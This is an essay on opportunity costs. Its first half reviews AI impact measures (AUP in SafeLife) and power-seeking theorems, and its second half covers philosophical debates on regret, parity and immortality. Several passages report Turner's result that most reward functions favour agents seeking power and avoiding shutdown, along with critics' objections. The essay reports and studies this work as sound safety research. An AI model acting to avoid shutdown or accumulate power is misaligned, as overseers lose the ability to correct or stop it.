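In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner and colleagues moved to SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earned rewards for building grey patterns or removing red ones. Its reward did not depend on the fragile green patterns nearby, and the researchers measured side effects by comparing where the green cells ended up with where they would have been without the agent.

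The gridworlds had dozens of states, but SafeLife has billions, so learning the values of random rewards on every state would have taken too long. Instead, a neural network learned to compress each view of the game into a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. The baseline was PPO, a standard training method, without any penalty.

| Task | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's | AUP's task reward |
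|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher than PPO's |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells keep appearing | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

An agent with a simpler penalty, applied to every changed cell, protected the green patterns better on two of these tasks but usually earned less reward. When new cells kept appearing, this agent wandered and usually earned nothing, because its penalty treated harmless changes like harmful ones.

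These results are encouraging but uneven. Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the same levels used for training. In a separate sweep of settings on the first task, the default version of AUP caused just over half of PPO's side effects, rather than 28%. Using four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than using one, which was the opposite of the gridworld result. They couldn't explain why.

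Turner suspects that one goal can be enough because destroying patterns lowers the agent's ability to reach most goals. The opportunity cost theorem doesn't guarantee this, only that the agent becomes less able to reach some goal. AUP works only if damage to the right goal also lowers the agent's ability to reach whichever goals the designers picked.

### Whose abilities, and which goals

AUP preserves the agent's own abilities, which aren't always the ones people care about. If a bicycle is useless for all of an agent's auxiliary goals, AUP may barely penalize the agent for throwing it into a river, even though the owner loses a way to get to work. *Be Considerate* (2021) points out this feature of AUP and instead has the agent weigh how its actions affect other agents.

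The designers could add auxiliary goals involving bicycles, but then they have to know what people value, and the method was meant to work without that knowledge. The discussion *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* considers whether any measure of impact can be both useful and neutral about values. A measure has to ignore irrelevant details, and restricting it to things people can perceive won't work, because people may not notice poisonous gas in a room. One response there is that an impact measure doesn't have to be fully neutral, and would still be worthwhile if choosing a broad sample of things people care about were easier than learning all of their values. That seems right, but it means AUP only reduces how much designers need to know about human values.

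In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) keep the form of the penalty but replace the auxiliary values with any scores that a group of overseers gives to actions. They adjust λ as the system runs to keep the long-run rate of bad outcomes near a chosen target.

### Ability averaged over many goals

Suppose the agent will eventually learn its true goal. Turner's dissertation works out how much it should value its options until then, if it has the same probability p of learning the goal at every step. It should act as if the reward in each state were

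(1−p) · (average reward there) + p · (average optimal value there),

with discount factor (1−p)γ. The averages run over the goals it might turn out to have.

For example, suppose neither P nor G has an exit, the two goals are equally likely, and the agent can wait at C. By this rule, waiting is better than picking a place at once exactly when p > (1−γ)/γ. This threshold is the interest rate that corresponds to the discount factor γ, about 11% per step at γ = 0.9 and 1% at γ = 0.99.

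The average optimal value is nearly the same thing as power. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

(1−γ)/γ · average of [V\*(s, R) − R(s)].

The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, and neither P nor G has an exit. Then P and G each have a power of 0.5, and C, from which the agent can still reach both, has a power of 0.67, as in the earlier three-room example.

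An agent at C therefore loses the same amount of power whichever way it goes, even though its choice has a two-way opportunity cost. Half of all goals favour P and half favour G, so we have no basis for predicting what the agent will do. A two-way cost requires only one goal that favours each option, but we need some imbalance between the options to predict that most goals favour one of them.

### When optimal policies keep options open

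The earlier choice between a sealed room and a hall leading to ten other sealed rooms has that imbalance. If only long-run average reward counts, any goal for which the single room is best can be turned into one that favours the hall by swapping the single room's reward with that of the first room off the hall. No two goals become the same after this swap, so among all the ways of distributing the same rewards over the states, at least as many favour the hall as the single room. Because the hall also leads to nine other rooms, strictly more favour the hall.

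Turner and colleagues prove a general version that compares two sets of long-run futures. If the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one, after some states are swapped, and the agent's other options share no states with either set, then for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. If the larger set also has an extra future that is strictly best for some goal, the same claim does not hold with the two sets reversed.

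When γ is below 1, the copy has to match step by step, a much harder condition to satisfy. The hall fails this condition because its rooms are one step further away. An agent that cares only about the next step is as likely to prefer the single room as the hall.

The result applies to shutdown, which many models represent as a state the agent can't leave. Shutdown is then only one of many possible long-run futures. Under most rearrangements of any reward function, an agent that maximises its average reward should therefore avoid shutdown if there are several other states where it could stay. In Turner and colleagues' Pac-Man example, which keeps the game's movements but not its usual scoring, most reward functions favour staying alive.

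"Most" here counts every rearrangement of rewards equally, but designers don't choose rewards at random. The theorem also concerns where agents end up, and they may pass through low-power states on the way. Seeking power can even be a detour for most goals, because power is an average over goals and a few goals with very large gains can raise it.

### From options to predictions about behaviour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks how much we could predict about a superintelligent agent, Sia, if we knew only that she was rational and had random desires. In a one-off decision, if two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour each, and random desires are equally likely to favour either. This follows from the earlier argument about a goal and its opposite.

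With three or more acts, one can be the most likely choice overall even when every pair is evenly matched. In one of Gallow's examples, the chances are 38%, 33% and 29%. The expected utility of an act with many possible outcomes averages over many desires, so it is seldom the highest. Sia is therefore biased towards acts that leave less to chance. This bias is hardly a drive for survival or resources, since keeping a new and disruptive agent running may make the future harder to predict.

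Resources are useful largely because they help with later choices, which one-off decisions leave out. When Gallow adds later choices, Sia becomes biased towards acts that allow more of them and towards preserving her present desires. But in an online discussion, Gallow pointed out that the two main biases conflict over power. More plans begin by gaining power, which favours it, but those plans also leave more to chance, which counts against it. Gallow didn't know which bias would be stronger.

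Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the idea. Tarsney ranks one option above another in power if it makes available every lottery the other does, and more. An agent with random goals is then more likely than not to choose the more powerful option. For example, suppose one option allows x or y and the other allows only x. Half the time the agent prefers y, so it chooses the larger set. The other half of the time it prefers x, which both options allow, and Tarsney breaks the tie at random. The agent therefore chooses the larger set 75% of the time.

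Sometimes the prediction is certain. If one option gives x, y and z a probability of one third each, and the other lets the agent pick any of the three, every agent that isn't indifferent among them will prefer the second option. Such an agent will even accept some small risk of a bad outcome to get the choice. Tarsney uses this to answer the objection that defining power as available options makes its value trivial.

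Tarsney's ranking is another form of the inclusion test. It ranks one option above another only when the first offers everything the second does and more, so it gives no prediction when choosing either option has an opportunity cost. Tarsney thinks that most if not all real choices involve such trade-offs, which limits what we can predict from the ranking. The exception is an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, because an option that makes almost every lottery available includes almost everything the alternatives offer.

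Other critics question whether an agent will pursue something just because it would be useful. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many ends, but becoming one isn't worth the effort. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly argues that showing that power would help with many of an agent's goals doesn't show that the agent would sacrifice its other goals for power, least of all if that meant disempowering humanity. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, raises five challenges to the leading theorems. These objections don't make the theorems false, but anyone using the theorems as forecasts has to show that real agents' goals and choices resemble those in the model.

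Turner came to share some of these doubts. In 2022, after finishing the dissertation, Turner called AUP pointless for aligning artificial general intelligence and regretted not leaving impact measures and power-seeking sooner. In 2024, Turner explained that the early work had imagined robots that learned from rewards alone and might smash a vase to clean a room faster. AI had instead developed through language models, which seem likely to understand that nobody wants the vase broken. Turner also objected to treating reward as the agent's goal, because training with a reward doesn't necessarily produce an agent that tries to maximise it, and sometimes thought of retracting *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Turner still thought AUP might help train language-model agents to check with people before taking drastic actions, although simply asking them to might work just as well.

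## Whether choosing always means losing something

People thought that choosing means losing something long before anyone proved a theorem about reward functions. The informal argument has three premises:

1. The options exclude each other, so the chooser can take only one.
2. Each option offers something the other lacks.
3. The chooser can't fully recover later what they pass over now.

If all three hold, the chooser gives up something for good. Four examples show how often they do.

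| Choice | Do the options exclude each other? | Does each offer something the other lacks? | Is it too late to recover what was passed over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A £20 note or a £10 note | Yes | No | Yes, if the offer is made once |
| Two identical tins of soup | Yes | No | Perhaps, but nothing depends on it |
| A career in law or in philosophy | Mostly | Yes | Mostly |
| Two films, both showing tonight and tomorrow | Tonight, yes | Yes | No |

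Only the choice of career comes close to meeting all three conditions. Even there, someone could practise law three days a week and teach philosophy on the other two. But that is a further option, and a part-time lawyer misses some of what a full-time lawyer gets.

Someone who takes a £20 note instead of a £10 note gives up nothing, because the £20 note buys everything the £10 note would. Other clearly better options lack something the worse option has. In *Hard Choices*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2017) remarks that a lifetime achievement obviously adds more to someone's well-being than a slice of apple pie. The achievement doesn't include any pie, though, so even a very easy choice can involve a small loss.

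### Whether a loss needs two kinds of value

Isaiah Berlin gave a well-known reason to expect options to differ in what they offer. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, he argued that some of the greatest goods can't exist together. For example, a government may have to restrict liberty to feed and house people. We therefore have to choose among these goods, and "every choice may entail an irreparable loss". Berlin thought a world containing all good things at once was incoherent as well as unattainable.

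Berlin wrote "may", and only some goods conflict in this way. Buying food, for example, doesn't require sacrificing liberty. When great goods do conflict, extra time doesn't help much. A country could have more liberty in one century and more welfare in the next, but it would never have both in full.

Berlin's examples involve different kinds of value, and many philosophers have thought that a loss is worth regretting only when the goods differ in kind. Johnson, commenting in a symposium held by the Brown Electronic Article Review Service, explained their reasoning. If the greater good is of the same kind as the lesser one, it lacks nothing that the lesser one has, so the chooser has nothing to regret.

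Thomas Hurka (1996), whose article was the subject of the symposium, rejects this reasoning. Hurka considers someone who values only pleasure and chooses

- a greater pleasure for one person over a lesser pleasure for another
- a greater pleasure at one time over a lesser pleasure at another time
- the greater pleasure of eating bagels over the lesser pleasure of discussing philosophy.

In each of these cases, the lesser pleasure isn't part of the greater one in the way that £10 is part of £20. Hurka therefore thinks it makes sense to regret missing the lesser pleasure a little, even though the choice was right. This follows from a general view that we should care about good things in proportion to how good they are. Before choosing, we should want the greater pleasure more but still want the lesser one somewhat. Afterwards, we should be glad of the greater pleasure and feel a smaller regret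 about missing the lesser one.

Hurka adds that the forgone outcome may have been better in one respect, namely for the person who missed out. Alison McIntyre (1996) objected that it is a kind of error to judge an outcome by one person's life and ignore the other's. Hurka wasn't sure whether this was right, but pointed out that the objection would apply equally to people who believe in several kinds of value. They say that someone who chose pleasure over knowledge can regret missing an outcome that was better with respect to knowledge, but judging an outcome by knowledge alone also ignores part of what matters.

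Michael Stocker (1996) agrees that regret can be rational when one person's pleasure comes at the expense of another's, but thinks such cases involve more than one value, because each person matters separately. By contrast, he sees nothing to regret in watching the film *Fargo* at a theatre on 68th Street instead of one on 83rd Street if the pleasure would have been exactly the same. Hurka replies that we could explain our concern about who gets the pleasure by valuing equality as well, and that the concern doesn't arise in the other two examples. Brad Hooker (1996) sides with Hurka and concludes that rational regret doesn't prove that there are several kinds of value.

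Hurka seems right that a loss doesn't require two kinds of value, but he needs some way to tell one good from another. Otherwise a shopper who buys one of two identical tins of soup could reasonably regret not getting the other. The pleasures in Hurka's examples differ in who has them, when they occur or what they feel like. The two screenings of *Fargo* don't differ in any of these ways, and neither do the two tins.

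A total such as optimal value doesn't include what a person gave up to get it. Suppose an evening of bagels is worth 10 to someone and an evening of philosophy is worth 6. By their own standards, they are 4 better off with the bagels than with the philosophy, so they lose nothing overall by choosing the bagels, though they still miss the philosophy.

### Options that are neither better, worse nor equal

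In the bagel example, one evening is better overall. Chang is interested in what she calls hard choices, where each option is better than the other in some relevant respects, yet neither seems at least as good as the other overall.

Chang argues that two options need not be equally good when neither is better than the other. In Chang's example, you taste some lemon sorbet and some apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. Someone then improves the pie by adding whipped cream. If the plain pie and the sorbet had been equally good, the improved pie would now have to be better than the sorbet. But you may well find that it isn't. In that case the sorbet is neither better than the plain pie, nor worse, nor equally good.

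Ignorance doesn't seem to explain this, since you are the authority on what tastes better to you. Chang thinks the same can happen when more is at stake, as in a choice between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year.

Chang describes such options as *on a par*. The difference between them is more than zero, but it doesn't favour either one. You can toss a coin between two equally good, identical tins of soup and lose nothing, but if two careers are on a par, you miss something whichever you choose, without the consolation of having taken the better one. A slightly higher salary in one career needn't make it the better choice.

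Some philosophers would say that careers as different as accounting and skydiving can't be compared at all. Chang discusses this choice in *The possibility of parity* (2002) and argues that such options can be compared, using what is known as the chaining argument. Mozart was clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor, so we can compare those two. We can then imagine a series of slightly better sculptors, ending with Michelangelo. If no small improvement can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, we can compare Mozart with Michelangelo too. Elson objects in *Heaps and Chains* (2014) that this argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable". Similar reasoning would show that a heap of sand stays a heap even as we remove its grains one by one.

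Elson's objection may well succeed, but the informal argument doesn't depend on whether it does. Someone who chooses law over philosophy gives up the rewards of philosophy whether the two careers are on a par or incomparable.

In *What's so Hard about Hard Choices?* (2024), Chang argues that people can settle a hard choice by committing themselves to one option. For example, committing to philosophy over law can make it true that you have most reason to be a philosopher. This might remove your doubts about the choice, but you still go without a lawyer's income.

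### Whose goals suffer

A person torn between law and philosophy usually cares about what each career offers. Turner's theorem also covers goals the chooser doesn't have, and if we include those, almost any two options satisfy the second premise. But the informal argument is about a loss to the chooser, so only the chooser's own goals count. Someone who likes money and takes the £20 note has lost nothing they care about.

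Luca Ferrero (2015), in *Agency, Scarcity, and Mortality*, distinguishes whether a choice involves a loss from how much the loss matters. Ferrero pictures a life as a route through branching paths. When someone takes one path, some features of the others may become permanently unavailable, with no equivalent later on. Ferrero calls these losses *permanent opportunity costs*. They exist even if every other path was so bad that no rational person would have taken it. How much they matter depends on what the other paths contained.

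Giving up an option that serves none of the chooser's current goals can become a loss to them later, if their goals change. Someone who enters law at 22 with no interest in philosophy may wish at 40 that they had studied it. The loss may also fall on another person, as in Hurka's first example, where somebody misses a pleasure whether or not the chooser cares about them.

### Limited time as a source of value

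It isn't always easy to say whether someone can recover what they passed over. In the example of the two films, seeing the second one tomorrow recovers it but uses up an evening that could have gone to something else. If someone has 5,000 free evenings left and 4,000 things to do with them, they can do everything and only need to choose an order. If they have 6,000 things to do, at least 1,000 will go undone, and postponing a film changes which ones but not how many.

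Most people have more things they would like to do than time to do them. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued that we need this limit on our time to have values at all. In *The Afterlife*, a Tanner lecture, he groups valuing something with caring about it and with its being important to us, setting aside the differences.

Ferrero quotes the main steps of Scheffler's argument. We make every decision knowing that our time is limited. Because we can't do everything, we have to set priorities by working out what is most worth doing and caring about. Our values are largely a response to that pressure. An immortal wouldn't face it, so Scheffler thinks it is "at best unclear" how far values would guide an immortal's life, and that imagining immortality in effect means imagining a life without human decisions.

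Scheffler similarly claims that we understand loss, illness, injury and danger partly through our knowledge that we will die and might die at any moment. If these ideas lost their meaning, he argues, health and safety would lose theirs too.

On this view, the third premise describes a condition of choice as well as an unfortunate fact about human life. If people could always recover what they had passed over, they would hardly be making choices in the usual sense. Scheffler concludes that wanting to live forever is confused, because an endless life would lack the things that make us want more life.

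People often misunderstand each other about immortality because they imagine different things, according to an Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies post on Scheffler's argument. Ferrero considers a world in which everyone is immortal and knows it, nobody ages, and overpopulation isn't necessarily a problem. These assumptions make Scheffler's case as strong as possible because they remove many of the ordinary reasons for hurry, whereas an immortal among mortals would keep losing friends.

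### How an endless life could still have costs

Ferrero's main reply is that Scheffler has confused two kinds of limit. The time available for a particular opportunity can be short even if life is endless. An immortal invited to two weddings on the same Saturday could live another million years and still never attend the one they missed. Niko Kolodny had made the same point more briefly in a published comment on Scheffler.

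Ferrero also describes what it would take to choose without permanently losing anything. The options would have to be equivalent or keep coming back, there would have to be room for mistakes and delays, and the agent would need enough time and ability to go through all the options in any order. Some mortals could meet these conditions. For example, someone who enjoys only chess and gardening, can do either on any day, and lives long enough to have their fill of both would lose nothing permanently by choosing one over the other. So a finite life is neither necessary nor sufficient for choices to involve permanent loss.

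An immortal who could do everything would still have to choose an order. Ferrero doesn't think this matters much. Some steps have to come before others, as when someone learns Greek before reading Homer in the original, but none of them is urgent. This seems right for films but less convincing for a toothache, because an immortal has good reason to see a dentist today and not in a hundred years. Ferrero points out that pain, disappointment and betrayal are bad when they happen, whatever comes later. That is a good answer to Scheffler's claim about injury and illness, but it doesn't fully answer the claim about priorities, since an immortal who delays loses only a tiny share of what life has to offer, just as a very patient agent who takes a reversible step loses only a tiny share of its optimal value.

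Lasting losses are a better answer. People who never die could still move permanently out of each other's reach. Some commitments also permanently rule out others. Someone who has kept a promise for a thousand years can still break it tomorrow, but once they do, they can never be a person who always kept it. If that is what they want to be, extra time can't help, because it depends on their whole life.

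Opportunities can also pass because the agent changes. Ferrero argues that we make detailed plans and commitments only for a limited stretch of the past and future. Beyond that, we expect to exist but can't say what we will care about. In a very long life, this stretch would move with the agent. An immortal who loves the piano now but puts off playing it might have lost interest in 300 years, and would then have missed the chance to play while it mattered to them. They would therefore have to set priorities within the period they can plan for, much as mortals do.

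The philosophers Aaron Smuts and Todd May have defended views closer to Scheffler's. They suggest that, given infinite time, every possible combination of opportunities will eventually occur. If so, an immortal never loses anything permanently, and such a life would lack urgency and shape. Ferrero agrees that a life like this would lack both, but doesn't accept that infinite time must bring every combination. Events might instead repeat in a fixed cycle or keep moving in one direction. An immortal who walks a kilometre further along an endless road each day will never see the first village again.

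Smuts also argues that if immortals have fixed abilities, they will eventually accomplish everything they can. Ferrero asks why their abilities should be fixed, and why a being with fixed abilities couldn't have a project that never ends.

In an environment with finitely many states, an agent can permanently lose access to states only a limited number of times, because each loss leaves it with fewer states to reach. With ten states, this can happen at most nine times. After the last loss, every state the agent can still reach remains reachable, whatever it chooses. Smuts's conclusion is therefore roughly right for a finite world in which only the agent's present state matters. For lasting losses to go on forever, as Ferrero imagines, new states must keep becoming available, or the agent must care about its history.

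Ferrero accepts that such a universe may be very different from ours, and conjectures that it is possible. This conjecture is enough to challenge Scheffler's claim that endless life is incoherent, but it gives us no reason to think anyone could have such a life.

Scheffler could still insist that danger has no full meaning without death. Ferrero responds by imagining someone who could die but never has to, and who might live forever if they keep avoiding fatal accidents through skill and luck. This person faces real danger and has more to lose than a mortal does. The possibility of death gives the danger its meaning, but Scheffler's argument depends on death being certain.

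### Running out of things to want

Bernard Williams had a different objection to endless life. *The Makropulos Case* (1973) takes its name from Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek who has used an elixir to remain 42 for 300 years. She has become bored and indifferent to everything, so she stops taking it and dies.

Williams thought her boredom was no accident. Some desires depend on our being alive anyway, such as wanting to be comfortable. Others, which he called *categorical*, give us a reason to go on living, such as wanting to finish a book or see a child grow up. An immortal with a fixed character would eventually satisfy all the categorical desires that suit that character. An immortal whose character kept changing might always find new ones, but then it isn't clear why someone living now should look forward to satisfying the desires of a person so unlike them.

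If Elina's character is fixed, the third premise of the informal argument fails too often. She can do everything she wants, in any order, and is eventually left with nothing she still wants to do. A changing character would bring the costs back, because she might have to give up the tastes that made her old life matter in order to acquire the ones that make a new life worth living.

John Martin Fischer published the best-known reply in 1994, in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad*. Some pleasures do exhaust themselves. Someone who climbs a mountain just to prove they can will probably not want to do it twice. Other pleasures, such as good food, music and friendship, are repeatable. We don't tire of them for good if we space them out and mix them with other things. An immortal with a fixed character could therefore go on enjoying life.

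Ferrero thinks Fischer's proposal is important but is cautious about relying on it. We know these pleasures only from finite lives, and we need an argument before assuming they would last forever.

Fischer's reply also does little to answer Scheffler. If the same pleasures keep returning, an immortal who skips a concert tonight can hear another one next week, and so loses little by choosing one pleasure over another. Ferrero makes the related point that an immortal who lives by repetition would lose further repetitions by dying, but would lose nothing by choosing between pleasures. So repeatable pleasures would keep an endless life pleasant, but its choices would stay serious only if the immortal could also miss some opportunities permanently.

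Other critics object that Williams asks more of immortal lives than of mortal ones. A. G. Gorman offers an interpretation of Williams that avoids this objection, but concludes that even the best version of the argument supports only the weaker claim that, while some people with unusual psychological features might enjoy living forever, nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. Mikel Burley (2009), in *Immortality and Meaning*, doubts that either side has firm grounds for its view and suspects that the debate still lacks a coherent basis.

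Ferrero thinks that choosing between a mortal and an immortal life would itself involve a loss, whichever we chose. Each offers something the other lacks, and they are probably too different to compare, so we could reasonably regret either choice.

The terms of the offer matter, however. Elina could stop taking her elixir, so she was not forced to live forever. Someone offered that elixir could still choose to die at 80, at 800 or never. If all that matters is how long they live and what they do, then by the inclusion test the elixir takes nothing away, and accepting it is a one-way difference. Someone who agrees with Scheffler would reply that a life of 80 years that could have continued differs from one that had to end, because only the second has a limit that forces us to set priorities. On that view, even an elixir we could stop taking would have an opportunity cost.
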